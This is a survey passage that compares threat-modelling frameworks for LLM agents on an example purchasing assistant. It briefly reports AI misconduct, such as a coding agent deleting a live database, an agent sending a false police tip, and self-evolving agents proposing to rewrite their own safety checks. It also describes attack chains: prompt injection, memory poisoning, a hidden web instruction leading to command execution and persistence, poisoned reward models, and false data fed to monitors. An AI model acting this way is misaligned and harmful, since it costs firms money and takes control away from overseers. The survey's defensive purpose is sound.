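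Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, use much finer divisions. Their model has 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. They argue that earlier schemes copy the engineers' workflow and so combine activities with different security problems. They start a new stage when at least one of three things changes enough to matter:

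- the attackers who can reach it
- the artifacts it exposes, such as datasets or model files
- the way someone gets access to those artifacts

The worked example from Batzolis and colleagues treats supervised fine-tuning and alignment as separate stages, though many schemes combine them. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from requests paired with good answers. In alignment, as they use the term, people compare answers and pick the better one. These choices train a reward model, a second model that scores answers and guides further training.

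| | Supervised fine-tuning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Someone who prepares the training data | Someone who ranks answers or trains the reward model |
| Exposed artifact | Pairs of requests and answers | Rankings and the reward model |
| Method | Planting instructions in the pairs | Giving false rankings, or building a hidden trigger into the reward model |

Preparing training pairs and ranking answers are worth separating because they need different checks. Suppose a dishonest seller wants purchasing agents to favour its glue. An accomplice who prepares training pairs could add answers that recommend the seller, and a reviewer might find these by reading the pairs. An accomplice who ranks answers could keep choosing whichever one mentions the seller, even if every answer is acceptable. To find this, the developer would have to compare that person's choices with other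 people's.

The example is clearer about attackers and artifacts than about access. In a small company, one employee might prepare the pairs and rank the answers from the same account. The rule would still allow two stages, since one difference can be enough, but it doesn't specify how large that difference must be. Batzolis and colleagues call the rule a guiding heuristic, so other researchers could apply it and get a different number of stages.

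They also leave some important differences within a single stage. Stage 4.11, on what agents have permission to do, covers both MCP and A2A. The maker of a poisoned tool, who works through tool descriptions, is a different attacker from the operator of a dishonest sales agent, who uses Agent Cards and messages. By the model's own rule, MCP and A2A could be separate stages. Batzolis and colleagues accept that they may have drawn too few boundaries where there is little published research.

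The last of the 32 stages is decommissioning, which few of the other frameworks reviewed include. Access keys can stay valid after a system is shut down, and an attacker can register the name of a withdrawn model. If the furniture maker replaced its assistant but forgot to cancel the old payment key, anyone who found the key might still be able to use it.

The full model has 53 units, including twelve further stages for day-to-day operations and nine categories of governance. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot to work with and suggest that organisations begin with the four layers. They derived the stages by analysing earlier literature and have not yet tested whether the finer divisions help find more threats.

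### The life of a single component

Researchers have also built lifecycle threat taxonomies for the components that an agent installs. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) divides the life of an MCP server into creation, operation and update. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a skill into creation, distribution, deployment and execution.

Comparing phases across products can expose a missing control. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, had to pass automated and human checks before publication, but the main marketplaces for skills don't require a security review. Li and colleagues cite a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace to steal passwords and other credentials. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. Without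 a check at the distribution phase, each user has to judge a skill alone, although a check would not have caught every malicious skill.

Li and colleagues combine the four phases with three layers of attack: how a malicious skill reaches a user and gains authority, what it does once active, and how its effects outlast the session or spread to other agents. They also record whether each of their 19 threat scenarios comes from the skills standard itself or from choices that individual products make, which helps to identify who could fix the problem. For example, the same skill can run in an isolated environment on Anthropic's programming interface but with all the user's privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation. A firm can change that by choosing a different setting, but only the standard's maintainers can require every skill to declare what access it needs and make the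 declaration binding.

### Who is responsible at each stage

Standards bodies use lifecycles mainly to assign duties. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as European standard EN 304 223, groups 13 principles into five phases: four for secure design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. Twelve of them name the roles mainly responsible. Developers create or adapt a system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data it uses.

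One organisation can have several roles. The furniture maker is a system operator, and would also be a developer if it adapted the assistant itself. Responsibility can also pass from one role to the next. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must then tell users. Since prompt injection may never be fully preventable, the AI company that trained the model would have to warn the IT department, which would have to warn the employees who place orders.

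The standard's phases show when an organisation should act, which may be long before an attack. For instance, the rule that a system should receive only the permissions it needs belongs to the design phase, although it limits damage while the system is running. ETSI's many principles for design and development therefore don't mean that it neglects attacks on working systems. Batzolis and colleagues instead define their stages by what an attacker can reach, so they place the manipulation of a working agent's permissions in the application layer.

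The ETSI standard covers AI systems in general. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but the three examples in its threat modelling requirement are data poisoning and two ways of learning about a model's training data from its outputs. A firm that followed the standard would have to assess the threats to its assistant, but it would need another source to learn about poisoned tool descriptions or hijacked sales agents.

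Batzolis and colleagues identify three handoffs of responsibility: from the people who prepare data to those who build the model, from model builders to distributors, and from the provider to the organisation that deploys the system. After the last handoff, the furniture maker would be responsible for human oversight and keeping logs, but would usually know little about how the provider trained the model.

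They also mapped requirements from the EU's AI Act, a voluntary framework by the US standards agency NIST, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 onto their layers. Of the 11 provisions that apply to the data and model layers, ten shape decisions, such as which data to use. All 22 provisions that apply to later layers require evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. Batzolis and colleagues conclude that an organisation could satisfy every later requirement even if nobody had verified its early choices. The neat split may partly reflect how they classified the provisions. They accept that other analysts might assign some provisions differently, but expect the main pattern to remain.

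### Agents that change themselves

A model's development normally ends before an agent starts work, but a self-evolving agent continues to change while people use it. Lin and colleagues divide this process into five stages. In the first, bootstrap, developers set up the initial agent. The other four stages follow the progress of a change to the agent. The agent proposes the change, evaluates it, commits it if it succeeds, and then serves users in its new form.

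They write the agent's state after t steps as

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where M is the model's parameters, C its prompts and memory, T its tools, and W the structure that connects them. The next state is

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and observed, and r is the feedback it received. Brief access can have a lasting effect because an attacker who plants one document changes τ once, but the result becomes part of θ, from which the agent computes every later state. In some agents, the rule f is also part of W, so the agent can rewrite the rule by which it changes.

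For example, a planted document might lead a purchasing agent to propose an ordering procedure that skips the check on a supplier's bank details. Evaluation should catch this, but if it measures only speed, the procedure scores well because it is faster. The agent then commits the procedure and uses it for every order. The attacks that persisted in Hermes show that a change can reach permanent storage without an effective security check.

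Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if some measure of success guides its changes. The ordinary purchasing assistant only accumulates notes, so it doesn't qualify. The false bank details in the five-week fraud therefore belong under memory in the operating cycle, not in this lifecycle.

Lin and colleagues cross the stages with five modules, giving a matrix of 25 cells, because stages alone would group very different problems together. The "brain" is the model itself, "cognitive resources" are the agent's prompts and memory, "execution" covers its tools, "self-design" its own structure, and "collective" its relations with other agents. At the propose stage, for example, the threat to the brain is corrupted training data, to cognitive resources a false memory, and to self-design a proposal to rewrite the safety checks. Each of these threats needs a different defence.

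Lin and colleagues rate 17 of the 25 cells as critical, meaning they found no effective defence, and seven as high, meaning the defences are insufficient. They consider only one partly mitigated. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and their experiments covered two products. The ratings are this severe partly because their definition of self-evolving excludes agents that wait for approval at every step. Requiring a person to approve each change, as OpenClaw does for new skills, is one of the simplest safeguards.

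### Attacks that do not stay in one stage

Techniques that work at several points are hard to classify in all these schemes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* divides the life of an LLM system into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. It points out that "poisoning" can refer to training data, a document collection, a tool description, a memory or the logs that a monitor reads. Prompt injection can likewise come from the user, a retrieved page, a stored note or a tool's output. A firm that files prompt injection under one stage may leave the other routes unguarded, but filing it under all of them makes the list long and repetitive.

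The survey therefore gives each attack five labels: the lifecycle stage, the security objective at risk, the attacker's capability, the mechanism and the layer of defence. A firm could then search for every attack that requires only control of a web page, whatever stage it affects. The drawback is that someone has to make five judgements about each attack, and two people may disagree.

An attack can also enter at one stage and cause harm at another. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted research on attacks by the step of the agent loop at which the failure appeared. Reasoning had the most papers, with 54, followed by action selection with 41. No other step had more than nine, and none of the papers concerned reflection, in which an agent reviews its own work. The survey notes that the entry point can be an earlier step, as in memory poisoning, so its counts are a poor guide to where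 a firm should put its first filter.

Zhang and colleagues try to solve this by sharing information between layers of defence. In AgentWard, each layer adds any signs of an attack to a common record, and no layer treats something as safe just because earlier layers let it through. Two weak signals together might then justify blocking an action when neither would alone. But the record they describe covers one session, so it might not connect the two signals in the five-week fraud unless the warning about the page stayed attached to the saved note.

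A taxonomy can also be organised around the attack. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, derive four layers from what they call the lifecycle of an attack: it enters, leads to an action, persists and then spreads. This keeps the parts of one attack together, but real attacks don't always follow that order. The false bank details, for example, persisted for five weeks before they led to a payment, unless saving the note counts as the first action.

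Some attacks cross stages because they target the systems that run the whole process. Batzolis and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls a developer's automated release system could introduce a poisoned model, falsify its test records, turn off the filters and suppress the alerts. They therefore treat operations as a separate pillar alongside the four layers instead of as one more stage.

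Loops are harder to represent because a later stage affects an earlier one. Developers may use feedback from users to train the next version of a model, so a malicious user can affect the data layer from the application layer. Batzolis and colleagues draw this loop in their model but don't give it its own stage, and they divide responsibility for it among feedback collection, data sourcing and operations. This division describes the work accurately, but each of the three groups may expect another to check for malicious feedback.

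ETSI requires organisations to screen data again when they revise a model in response to feedback, and recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model. Repeating checks works when someone decides to make an update and can see that it is a large one. It is less reliable for skills. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) ends its six-stage lifecycle with "evolution" because an agent may start using a changed skill without anyone reviewing it again, so the user's approval applies to a version that is no longer running. Repeating checks works even less well for memory, because the purchasing assistant changes slightly each time it saves a note about an order, and none of those changes is large enough to count as an update.

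## Threat models built on properties, attacker techniques, risk lists and layers

The furniture maker can start from the security properties it wants to protect, the techniques attackers use, a list of serious risks, or the layers of its system, instead of sorting threats by stage. These starting points lead to different procedures and results.

| Approach | What goes in | Procedure | What comes out |
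|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A drawing of the system's parts and data flows | Check each part for six kinds of threat | Threats attached to parts of the drawing |
| MITRE ATLAS | A description of a system, or a report of an incident | Match it to catalogued attacker techniques | A chain of attacker steps, with known countermeasures |
| OWASP's list for agents | An inventory of the agent's tools, credentials, memory and contacts | Check it against ten risks | A short list of risks and controls |
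| MAESTRO and Chu's model | An inventory of components | Assign components to layers, then look for threats within and between layers | Threats and defences for each layer |

### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

Microsoft developed STRIDE for ordinary software. The name stands for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a different security property.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example for the purchasing assistant |
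|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An email imitates a message from the finance director |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a supplier's bank details in the assistant's memory |
| Repudiation | Accountability | An employee denies placing an order, and the logs can't settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant tells a seller the firm's budget |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages stops the assistant from ordering |
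| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger's email causes a payment that the stranger had no right to make |

The analyst begins by drawing a data-flow diagram. It shows outside entities (such as people and other companies' systems), processes (running programs), data stores, and the flows of data between them. Lines across the diagram mark the trust boundaries.

The analyst then goes through the drawing part by part. By convention, all six threats can apply to a process, while mainly tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to a flow or a store. An outside entity may be an impostor or may deny its actions. For the arrow that carries email into the purchasing assistant, the analyst might write that an outsider could forge a message from the finance director. For each threat on the resulting list, somebody has to choose a countermeasure or accept the risk.

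### Where an agent strains the diagram

Data-flow diagrams work well when a program's code determines where data can go. If a program only copies invoices from a mailbox to an archive, nothing written in an invoice should make it send money. In the purchasing assistant, the model's output determines where data goes. The model receives text from seven sources: employees, the supplier's agent, the mailbox, the browser, the payment tool, the system prompt and its memory. It can take six actions: reply to an employee, message the supplier's agent, send mail, fill in a web form, make a payment or save a note. The diagram needs only 13 arrows, one for each source and one for each action, but text from any source can affect any action, so there are 42 combinations. Attacks that pass through memory add longer paths.

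The assistant also has three roles that the diagram normally keeps separate: it is a service for employees, a user with an account on the payment tool, and a channel for other people's words between a web page and the memory. An analyst who draws it as a user of the payment tool will check for spoofing there, and the check will pass because the request does come from the assistant. The stranger whose email prompted the payment doesn't appear at that boundary.

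Analysts can adapt the diagram by labeling each arrow with everyone who might have written the text it carries. They can also draw a trust boundary between the model and the harness, and treat every tool call as a request from an untrusted party. The harness can enforce a spending limit at that boundary.

### What ASTRIDE adds

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. The category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and interference with the agent's reasoning.

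ASTRIDE also automates the analysis, starting from an image of a data-flow diagram that the user supplies. Three models that can read images, each fine-tuned on diagrams with labelled threats, independently propose threats. Then gpt-oss, a reasoning model from OpenAI, compares the proposals and writes a single list with each threat's category, affected component and countermeasure.

A program generated the roughly 1,200 diagrams used for fine-tuning, and a sixth of them were reserved for testing. Tests on that set can measure how well the models reproduce the generated labels, but not whether an experienced analyst would find the same threats in a real system. The method also depends on the diagram being complete, and a diagram won't include skills that the agent installs after it is drawn.

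The new category, A, overlaps with STRIDE's original six because they describe what goes wrong, while A describes how the attacker did it. If a planted instruction makes an agent send out a private file, the threat is both an agent-specific attack and information disclosure. The overlap does little harm if the analyst records both, and a separate heading for prompt injection may remind an analyst who would otherwise forget it.

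### The case for keeping STRIDE

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, accepts that STRIDE is a good starting point but argues that it needs substantial additions for agents. Huang says it doesn't cover poisoned training data or inputs crafted to fool a model, and doesn't explicitly address interactions among several agents.

But STRIDE's categories are broad enough to include most of these. Poisoning a training set is tampering with a data store, a forged message between agents is spoofing, and a planted instruction that triggers a payment is elevation of privilege, regardless of why the model followed it. Huang's own framework, MAESTRO, supports this reading, since its threats include impersonation, data tampering, repudiation, data leakage, denial of service and privilege escalation, which are STRIDE's six categories under similar names. Many engineers also already know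 STRIDE, and an agent is mostly ordinary software with ordinary flaws.

STRIDE is less helpful to analysts who don't know how agents fail. Someone who has never heard of indirect prompt injection is unlikely to realize from the word "tampering" that a product review can act as a command. Some harms also don't clearly violate any of the six properties. For example, the assistant might buy a glue because a customer exaggerated its quality in a review. The reviewer is genuine, nobody has altered the page, and the assistant has permission to buy.

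Privacy needs a separate analysis. Huang describes LINDDUN, a method similar to STRIDE that covers only privacy threats. STRIDE treats it as a threat if people can deny what they did, while LINDDUN treats it as a threat if they can't. A permanent record of every employee's requests to the purchasing assistant would help the firm investigate a fraud, but it would also show in detail how each employee works.

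### MITRE ATLAS

Analysts can use a catalogue of past attacks to answer some of the questions STRIDE raises. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one for AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). ATLAS groups attacks by tactic (the attacker's immediate aim, such as stealing passwords) and technique (a way to achieve that aim).

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks. The other two, which are specific to AI, are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by practising on a similar model. The newest tactic, from October 2025, is lateral movement, in which an attacker who has entered one system takes control of others. MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets for this because they often have more permissions than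 ordinary user accounts. The Binance hackers' use of an internal AI tool to reach two engineers' devices would count as lateral movement.

Published totals for the techniques disagree, mostly because the catalogue keeps growing, so a total is useful only with a version number. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0, in October 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* cites MITRE's change log for 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in version 5.1.0, a month later. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

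MITRE tags each ATLAS technique with the kinds of system it applies to, including agentic AI, and with a level of maturity. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Many of the techniques in ATLAS have not yet been seen in a real attack.

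In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. The table gives some of the techniques it covered.

| Tactic | Technique | Maturity | A countermeasure from MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Compromising third-party software, such as a skill | Realized | Limit the permissions of tools |
| Persistence | Poisoning the agent's memory or current conversation | Demonstrated | Harden the memory |
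| Defense evasion | Changing the agent's configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Credential access | Collecting credentials through the agent's tools | Demonstrated | Limit the agent's privileges |
| Exfiltration | Sending data out through a tool | Realized | Require human approval |
| Impact | Destroying data through a tool | Demonstrated | Require human approval |

MITRE presents these as unique to OpenClaw, but memory poisoning and configuration changes had been in ATLAS since October 2025. Firms that use other agents should consider them too.

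To use ATLAS on a new system, an analyst selects the techniques tagged for agents and considers, tactic by tactic, how an attacker might carry them out. After an incident, the analyst matches each event to a technique. For example, in one of the OpenClaw cases, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer made a web page with a hidden instruction that imitated OpenClaw's control tokens. When the agent read the page (initial access), the model called a tool that can run any command (execution). The resulting script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts (persistence), and the attacker could then send new commands from a remote server (command and control).

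Listing the steps in the chain helps a firm decide where to break it. A rule against running commands after reading untrusted text would stop the attack at the second step. A filter on outgoing connections might block contact with the remote server, but only after the attacker's script had run. Security teams can also replay such chains against their own systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for testing prompt injection against company chatbots.

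MITRE uses maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is, but it is a rough guide at best, because one real incident is enough to make a technique "realized", even if nobody repeats it. In the OpenClaw investigation, security researchers were behind all four cases, including a poisoned skill with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. Such cases are good evidence that an attack works but weaker evidence that criminals will choose it.

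Accidents also don't fit easily into ATLAS. Its definition of every tactic begins with what "the adversary" is trying to do, but there was no adversary when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

A small firm may not have time to search a catalogue of this size. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is known for much shorter lists, and in December 2025 it released one for agents. The table combines the definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) with the incidents named in the project leaders' announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

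| Risk | What happens | Named incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's aims or decisions | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for example because it has too many permissions | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plugin, prompt or agent changes behaviour or exposes data | GitHub MCP exploit |
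| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored or retrieved information affects later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Unprotected messages let an attacker impersonate an agent or inject text | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through connected agents | None |
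| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust the agent too much and approve harmful actions or reveal secrets | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent does harm while appearing legitimate | Replit |

OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisations contributed over more than a year of research and review. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe thousands of comments on the drafts and a review board including members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. They give no formula or vote to explain why goal hijacking is ranked first and rogue agents last, so risk 2 is not necessarily worse than risk 6. The list is better evidence of what a large group of specialists worries about than of how often each problem occurs.

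Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks "are not theoretical", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, the example for the top risk, and it has no known victims. The four risks without a named incident include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents, for which much of the published evidence comes from laboratory systems.

The entries also differ in kind. A supply chain vulnerability is a way in, tool misuse is an action, and a cascading failure is a consequence, so one attack can fall under several entries. TechRepublic describes a hijacked goal leading to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the agent too much. Counting these as four separate risks would overstate the number of attacks, although each might still need its own control.

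To apply the list, a firm first records what each agent can reach, then considers how each risk could arise and what would limit it. For risk 3, the furniture maker might notice that the purchasing assistant uses one payment credential for all employees, so the payment tool can't distinguish one employee's requests from another's. The firm could issue a separate credential for each employee. For risk 9, it might notice that the model writes its own approval requests, and it could have the harness write them instead. The exercise could take an afternoon, and this speed is probably the list's main advantage.

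OWASP also recommends "least agency", which goes further than least privilege by limiting an agent's autonomy to what its task needs. The purchasing assistant may need permission to pay suppliers, but it doesn't necessarily need to decide by itself when to pay them. OWASP's list is also broader than ATLAS because its rogue agents entry includes agents that go wrong without an attacker, as in the Replit incident, where a coding agent deleted a live database.

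OWASP keeps a separate top ten for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in September, along with a standard for controlling agents. In product advertisements, "the OWASP Top 10" may mean either list.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Layered models divide a system into layers to try to establish which part should contain each control, which a list of risks leaves open. One such model is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), which Huang published in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

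| Layer | What it covers | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document collections and retrieval | Someone poisons the documents that the agent retrieves |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one server to another |
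| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker feeds false data to the monitors |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that span the other layers, including AI security agents | An attacker takes over a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users, applications and one another | A registry lists a malicious agent |

An analyst assigns each component of the system to a layer and starts from Huang's list of threats for that layer. The analyst then looks for attacks that cross layers, rates each threat by likelihood and impact, and plans countermeasures. The firm carries out the countermeasures and watches for new threats.

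In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, someone exploits a flaw in a container (layer 4) to reach a running agent, then puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). The model learns from that data at its next update (layer 1). The last step wouldn't apply to the furniture maker, which doesn't train its own model. But its assistant would still read the malicious data, and that could be enough to cause a false payment.

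MAESTRO is more useful than the other approaches for parts of the system that have little to do with language models. An analyst who thinks only about prompts might overlook the monitoring tools, which can leak secrets through their logs or stop reporting attacks.

Its coverage of agents is less even. Of the 50 threats that Huang lists under the seven layers, 13 belong to the agent ecosystem, which combines tool misuse, goal manipulation, false reviews and attacks on pricing. Prompt injection isn't listed under any layer and appears only in a later list of design patterns, as a threat to chat agents with few restrictions. Some threats, such as data poisoning and denial of service, recur in several layers, so a threat's layer doesn't always show who should deal with it.

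### Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model

Chu's survey also uses seven layers but draws them around what an agent takes on trust.

| Layer | What the agent or its operator trusts | Examples of threats | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The model's trained weights | Jailbreaks, hidden triggers | Training on attacks |
| 2. Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | Hijacked plans, reward hacking | Checks on plans |
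| 3. Memory | Retrieved notes and documents | Memory poisoning, privacy leaks | Records of each note's source |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool outputs | Indirect prompt injection | Sandboxes, least privilege |
| 5. Coordination | Messages from other agents | Infectious prompts, collusion | Signed messages |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | Tool poisoning, compromised suppliers | Signed code, a list of components |
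| 7. Governance | Logs as a true record of the agent's intent | Harm that nobody can attribute | Behaviour monitoring, regulation |

The two models number their layers similarly but define them differently. Huang's ecosystem is a marketplace in which agents operate, while Chu's is what a firm installs before the agent starts. A fake sales agent would belong to layer 7 in MAESTRO but layer 5 in Chu's model. Chu separates memory from tools but has no separate layer for servers and containers.

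Chu places two parts of the attack surface in different layers only if an attack on one can't be detected at the other without extra monitoring, and the defences that work for one don't apply to the other. The foundation and cognitive layers are hard to separate this way because the same weights produce both the model's general behaviour and its reasoning about a task. Chu separates them by what the attacker manipulates, which is the trained weights in the foundation layer and the goals and plans in the current prompt in the cognitive layer. The layers are therefore a way to locate controls and don't have to be physically separate components.

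An analyst using Chu's model assigns each component to a layer, notes what that layer trusts, and chooses a defence for when the trust is misplaced. Chu argues that this produces better advice than a risk label, citing two incidents that would both count as insecure plugins on OWASP's 2023 list for language models. In one, an email tool secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, files in a software project led GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. Chu assigns the email tool to the ecosystem layer, where a firm should verify a tool before using it, and the project files to the tool layer, where a sandbox would limit the damage.

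The comparison is weaker than it looks. Chu chose the OWASP labels, and OWASP's newer list for agents has separate entries for supply chains and unexpected code execution, which would probably distinguish these two incidents as well. Chu also says that three of the other examples share the prompt injection label, but the survey's own table labels one of them training data poisoning. Another example contains a factual error. Chu writes that the token strings attackers find by automated search get past filters for improbable text, but such strings are usually gibberish, and those filters tend to catch them.

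### What a defence in one layer can detect

Chu supports the layered approach with a mathematical claim, the defence non-transferability proposition, that a defence that reads only one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

Let Xᵢ be everything a defence can read in layer i, and let the defence's decision be a fixed function g of Xᵢ and nothing else. Chu calls such a defence pure. An attack is confined to layer j if its malicious content appears only there and the probability distribution of what appears in every other layer stays the same. Then, whenever i and j are different layers,

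P(g(Xᵢ) = alert | attack) = P(g(Xᵢ) = alert | no attack)

This follows because Xᵢ has the same distribution with and without the attack, so any function of Xᵢ does too. For example, an email filter that wrongly flags 2 percent of ordinary messages would still flag 2 percent of messages during an attack confined to the agent's memory, and an alert would contain no information about the attack.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. In the main text, Chu assumes only that the layers share no content and that the attacker's content is in one of them, which isn't enough to prove the result. For example, a saved note and a payment request are different objects in different layers, yet a false account number in the note can change the account number in the request. A monitor that reads only payment requests could then detect an unfamiliar account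 without access to the note.

Chu's appendix closes this gap by requiring that the attack leave every other layer's distribution unchanged. This makes the proof work but excludes most attacks that matter. A poisoned memory, for example, does no harm until it affects something outside memory, such as a payment, an email or the agent's advice, and the attack is then no longer confined to one layer.

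The layers also overlap more in a running agent than in the threat model. Chu's example of a pure defence is a filter that reads tokens and so can't inspect notes that a memory system stores in numerical form. But when the agent retrieves a note, the harness puts it into the prompt as tokens, which the filter can read. Text from a web page can similarly appear in a tool result, then a saved note, then a message to another agent.

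Chu accepts part of this, stating in the appendix that the theorem doesn't cover attacks that span layers or defences that read several layers. Elsewhere, Chu says that dangerous attacks often span layers. The survey describes three common chains, none of which the theorem covers as a whole. In one, a tool's output plants a false memory, which later causes harm that nobody can trace. In another, a compromised supplier delivers a model with a hidden trigger, which later changes the agent's reasoning. In the third, an infectious message spreads between agents and defeats each model's safety training.

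Chu nevertheless concludes that every layer without its own defence is exploitable in the worst case. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't follow from the proposition, because an attacker who enters through an undefended layer may still have to get past a defended one to do damage. For example, a payment tool that accepts only accounts on the finance department's list will reject the attacker's account whether the number came from an email, a poisoned note or another agent.

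The proposition is most useful for testing individual safeguards. The firm can check what each safeguard reads and whether a given attack would change any of it. A signature check on the supplier's Agent Card reads only the card and the signature, so it can't detect a false note in the assistant's memory.

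## The approaches compared on the same system

The five-week payment fraud is a good case for comparing these approaches because it involves a web page, the assistant's memory, the payment tool and another company's agent. The attacker puts a false bank account on a supplier's website, and the assistant saves it in a note and later pays the attacker because of that note. The table shows one way to classify the fraud under six approaches, with Chu's model representing the layered ones.

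| Approach | Label for the fraud | Steps it captures | Control it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three interfaces | An attack from the environment, then harm to the user | Reading the page, paying, messaging the sales agent, reporting back | Compare each page's source with what a browser displays | The five weeks in memory |
| Five-stage operating cycle | Input, memory, decision and execution | Everything from reading the page to paying | Check the account when saving the note and again before paying | The break-in at the supplier's website |
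| STRIDE | Tampering, then elevation of privilege | The altered page, the false note, the payment | Let the payment tool pay only approved accounts | The order of the steps |
| MITRE ATLAS | Memory poisoning, then impact | Planting the note, causing the loss | Harden the memory and require human approval of payments | Where in the firm's own system each control belongs |
| OWASP's list for agents | Memory and context poisoning, then tool misuse | The false note, the payment | Check notes before saving them and record their sources | The order of the steps |
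| Chu's layers | Tool execution and memory | The page as a tool's output, the note, the payment | Record each note's source and limit the payment tool's permissions | The five-week delay, which Chu's separate time classes cover |

Some of these labels are debatable. OWASP's first risk, goal hijack, covers malicious content that changes an agent's aims or decisions. The assistant always aimed to pay the supplier, but its decision about which account to use changed, so an analyst could reasonably include or omit this label.

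That choice can affect which controls a firm considers. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes OWASP's May 2026 mapping between its ten risks and AIUC-1, a standard that independent auditors use to certify agents. The mapping lists preventing unauthorised actions and restricting unsafe tool calls among the primary requirements for goal hijack and tool misuse, but not for memory poisoning. A firm that classified the whole fraud as memory poisoning might improve its logs but never restrict which accounts the assistant can pay. Schneider labels each step of an attack separately, which makes this mistake less likely.

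The result of a STRIDE analysis depends on whether the analyst reviews each component separately or traces data between them. Schneider argues that a review of each component can miss an attack like EchoLeak, because every component works as designed. It could also miss the payment fraud, because the page belongs to an approved supplier, the assistant has permission to save notes, the employee is genuine and the payment is below the limit. An analyst who traces the account number from the page to the payment tool will see that a stranger chose where the firm's money went, which is elevation of privilege. Schneider's objection applies more to a common way of using STRIDE than to its categories.

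All six approaches look for threats, so none of them leads the analyst to consider the supplier's sales agent as a safeguard. Before paying, the assistant could ask that agent to confirm new bank details, instead of telling it about the payment afterwards. This would help only if the attacker, who had already broken into the supplier's website, did not also control the agent.

### Which approaches complement each other

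The labels differ because the approaches answer different questions.

| Question | Approach | Decision it helps the firm make |
|---|---|---|
| Where can an attack enter? | Three interfaces | Which incoming text to distrust |
| When can someone stop it? | Lifecycle taxonomies | Whether to check when the assistant reads, saves or pays |
| What would it violate? | STRIDE | Which harms to prevent |
| How do attackers behave? | ATLAS | Which attacks to rehearse |
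| Which component needs the control? | Layered models | Who builds and maintains each check |

OWASP's list has no row because it mixes entry points, actions and consequences. It is mainly useful for deciding what to look at first.

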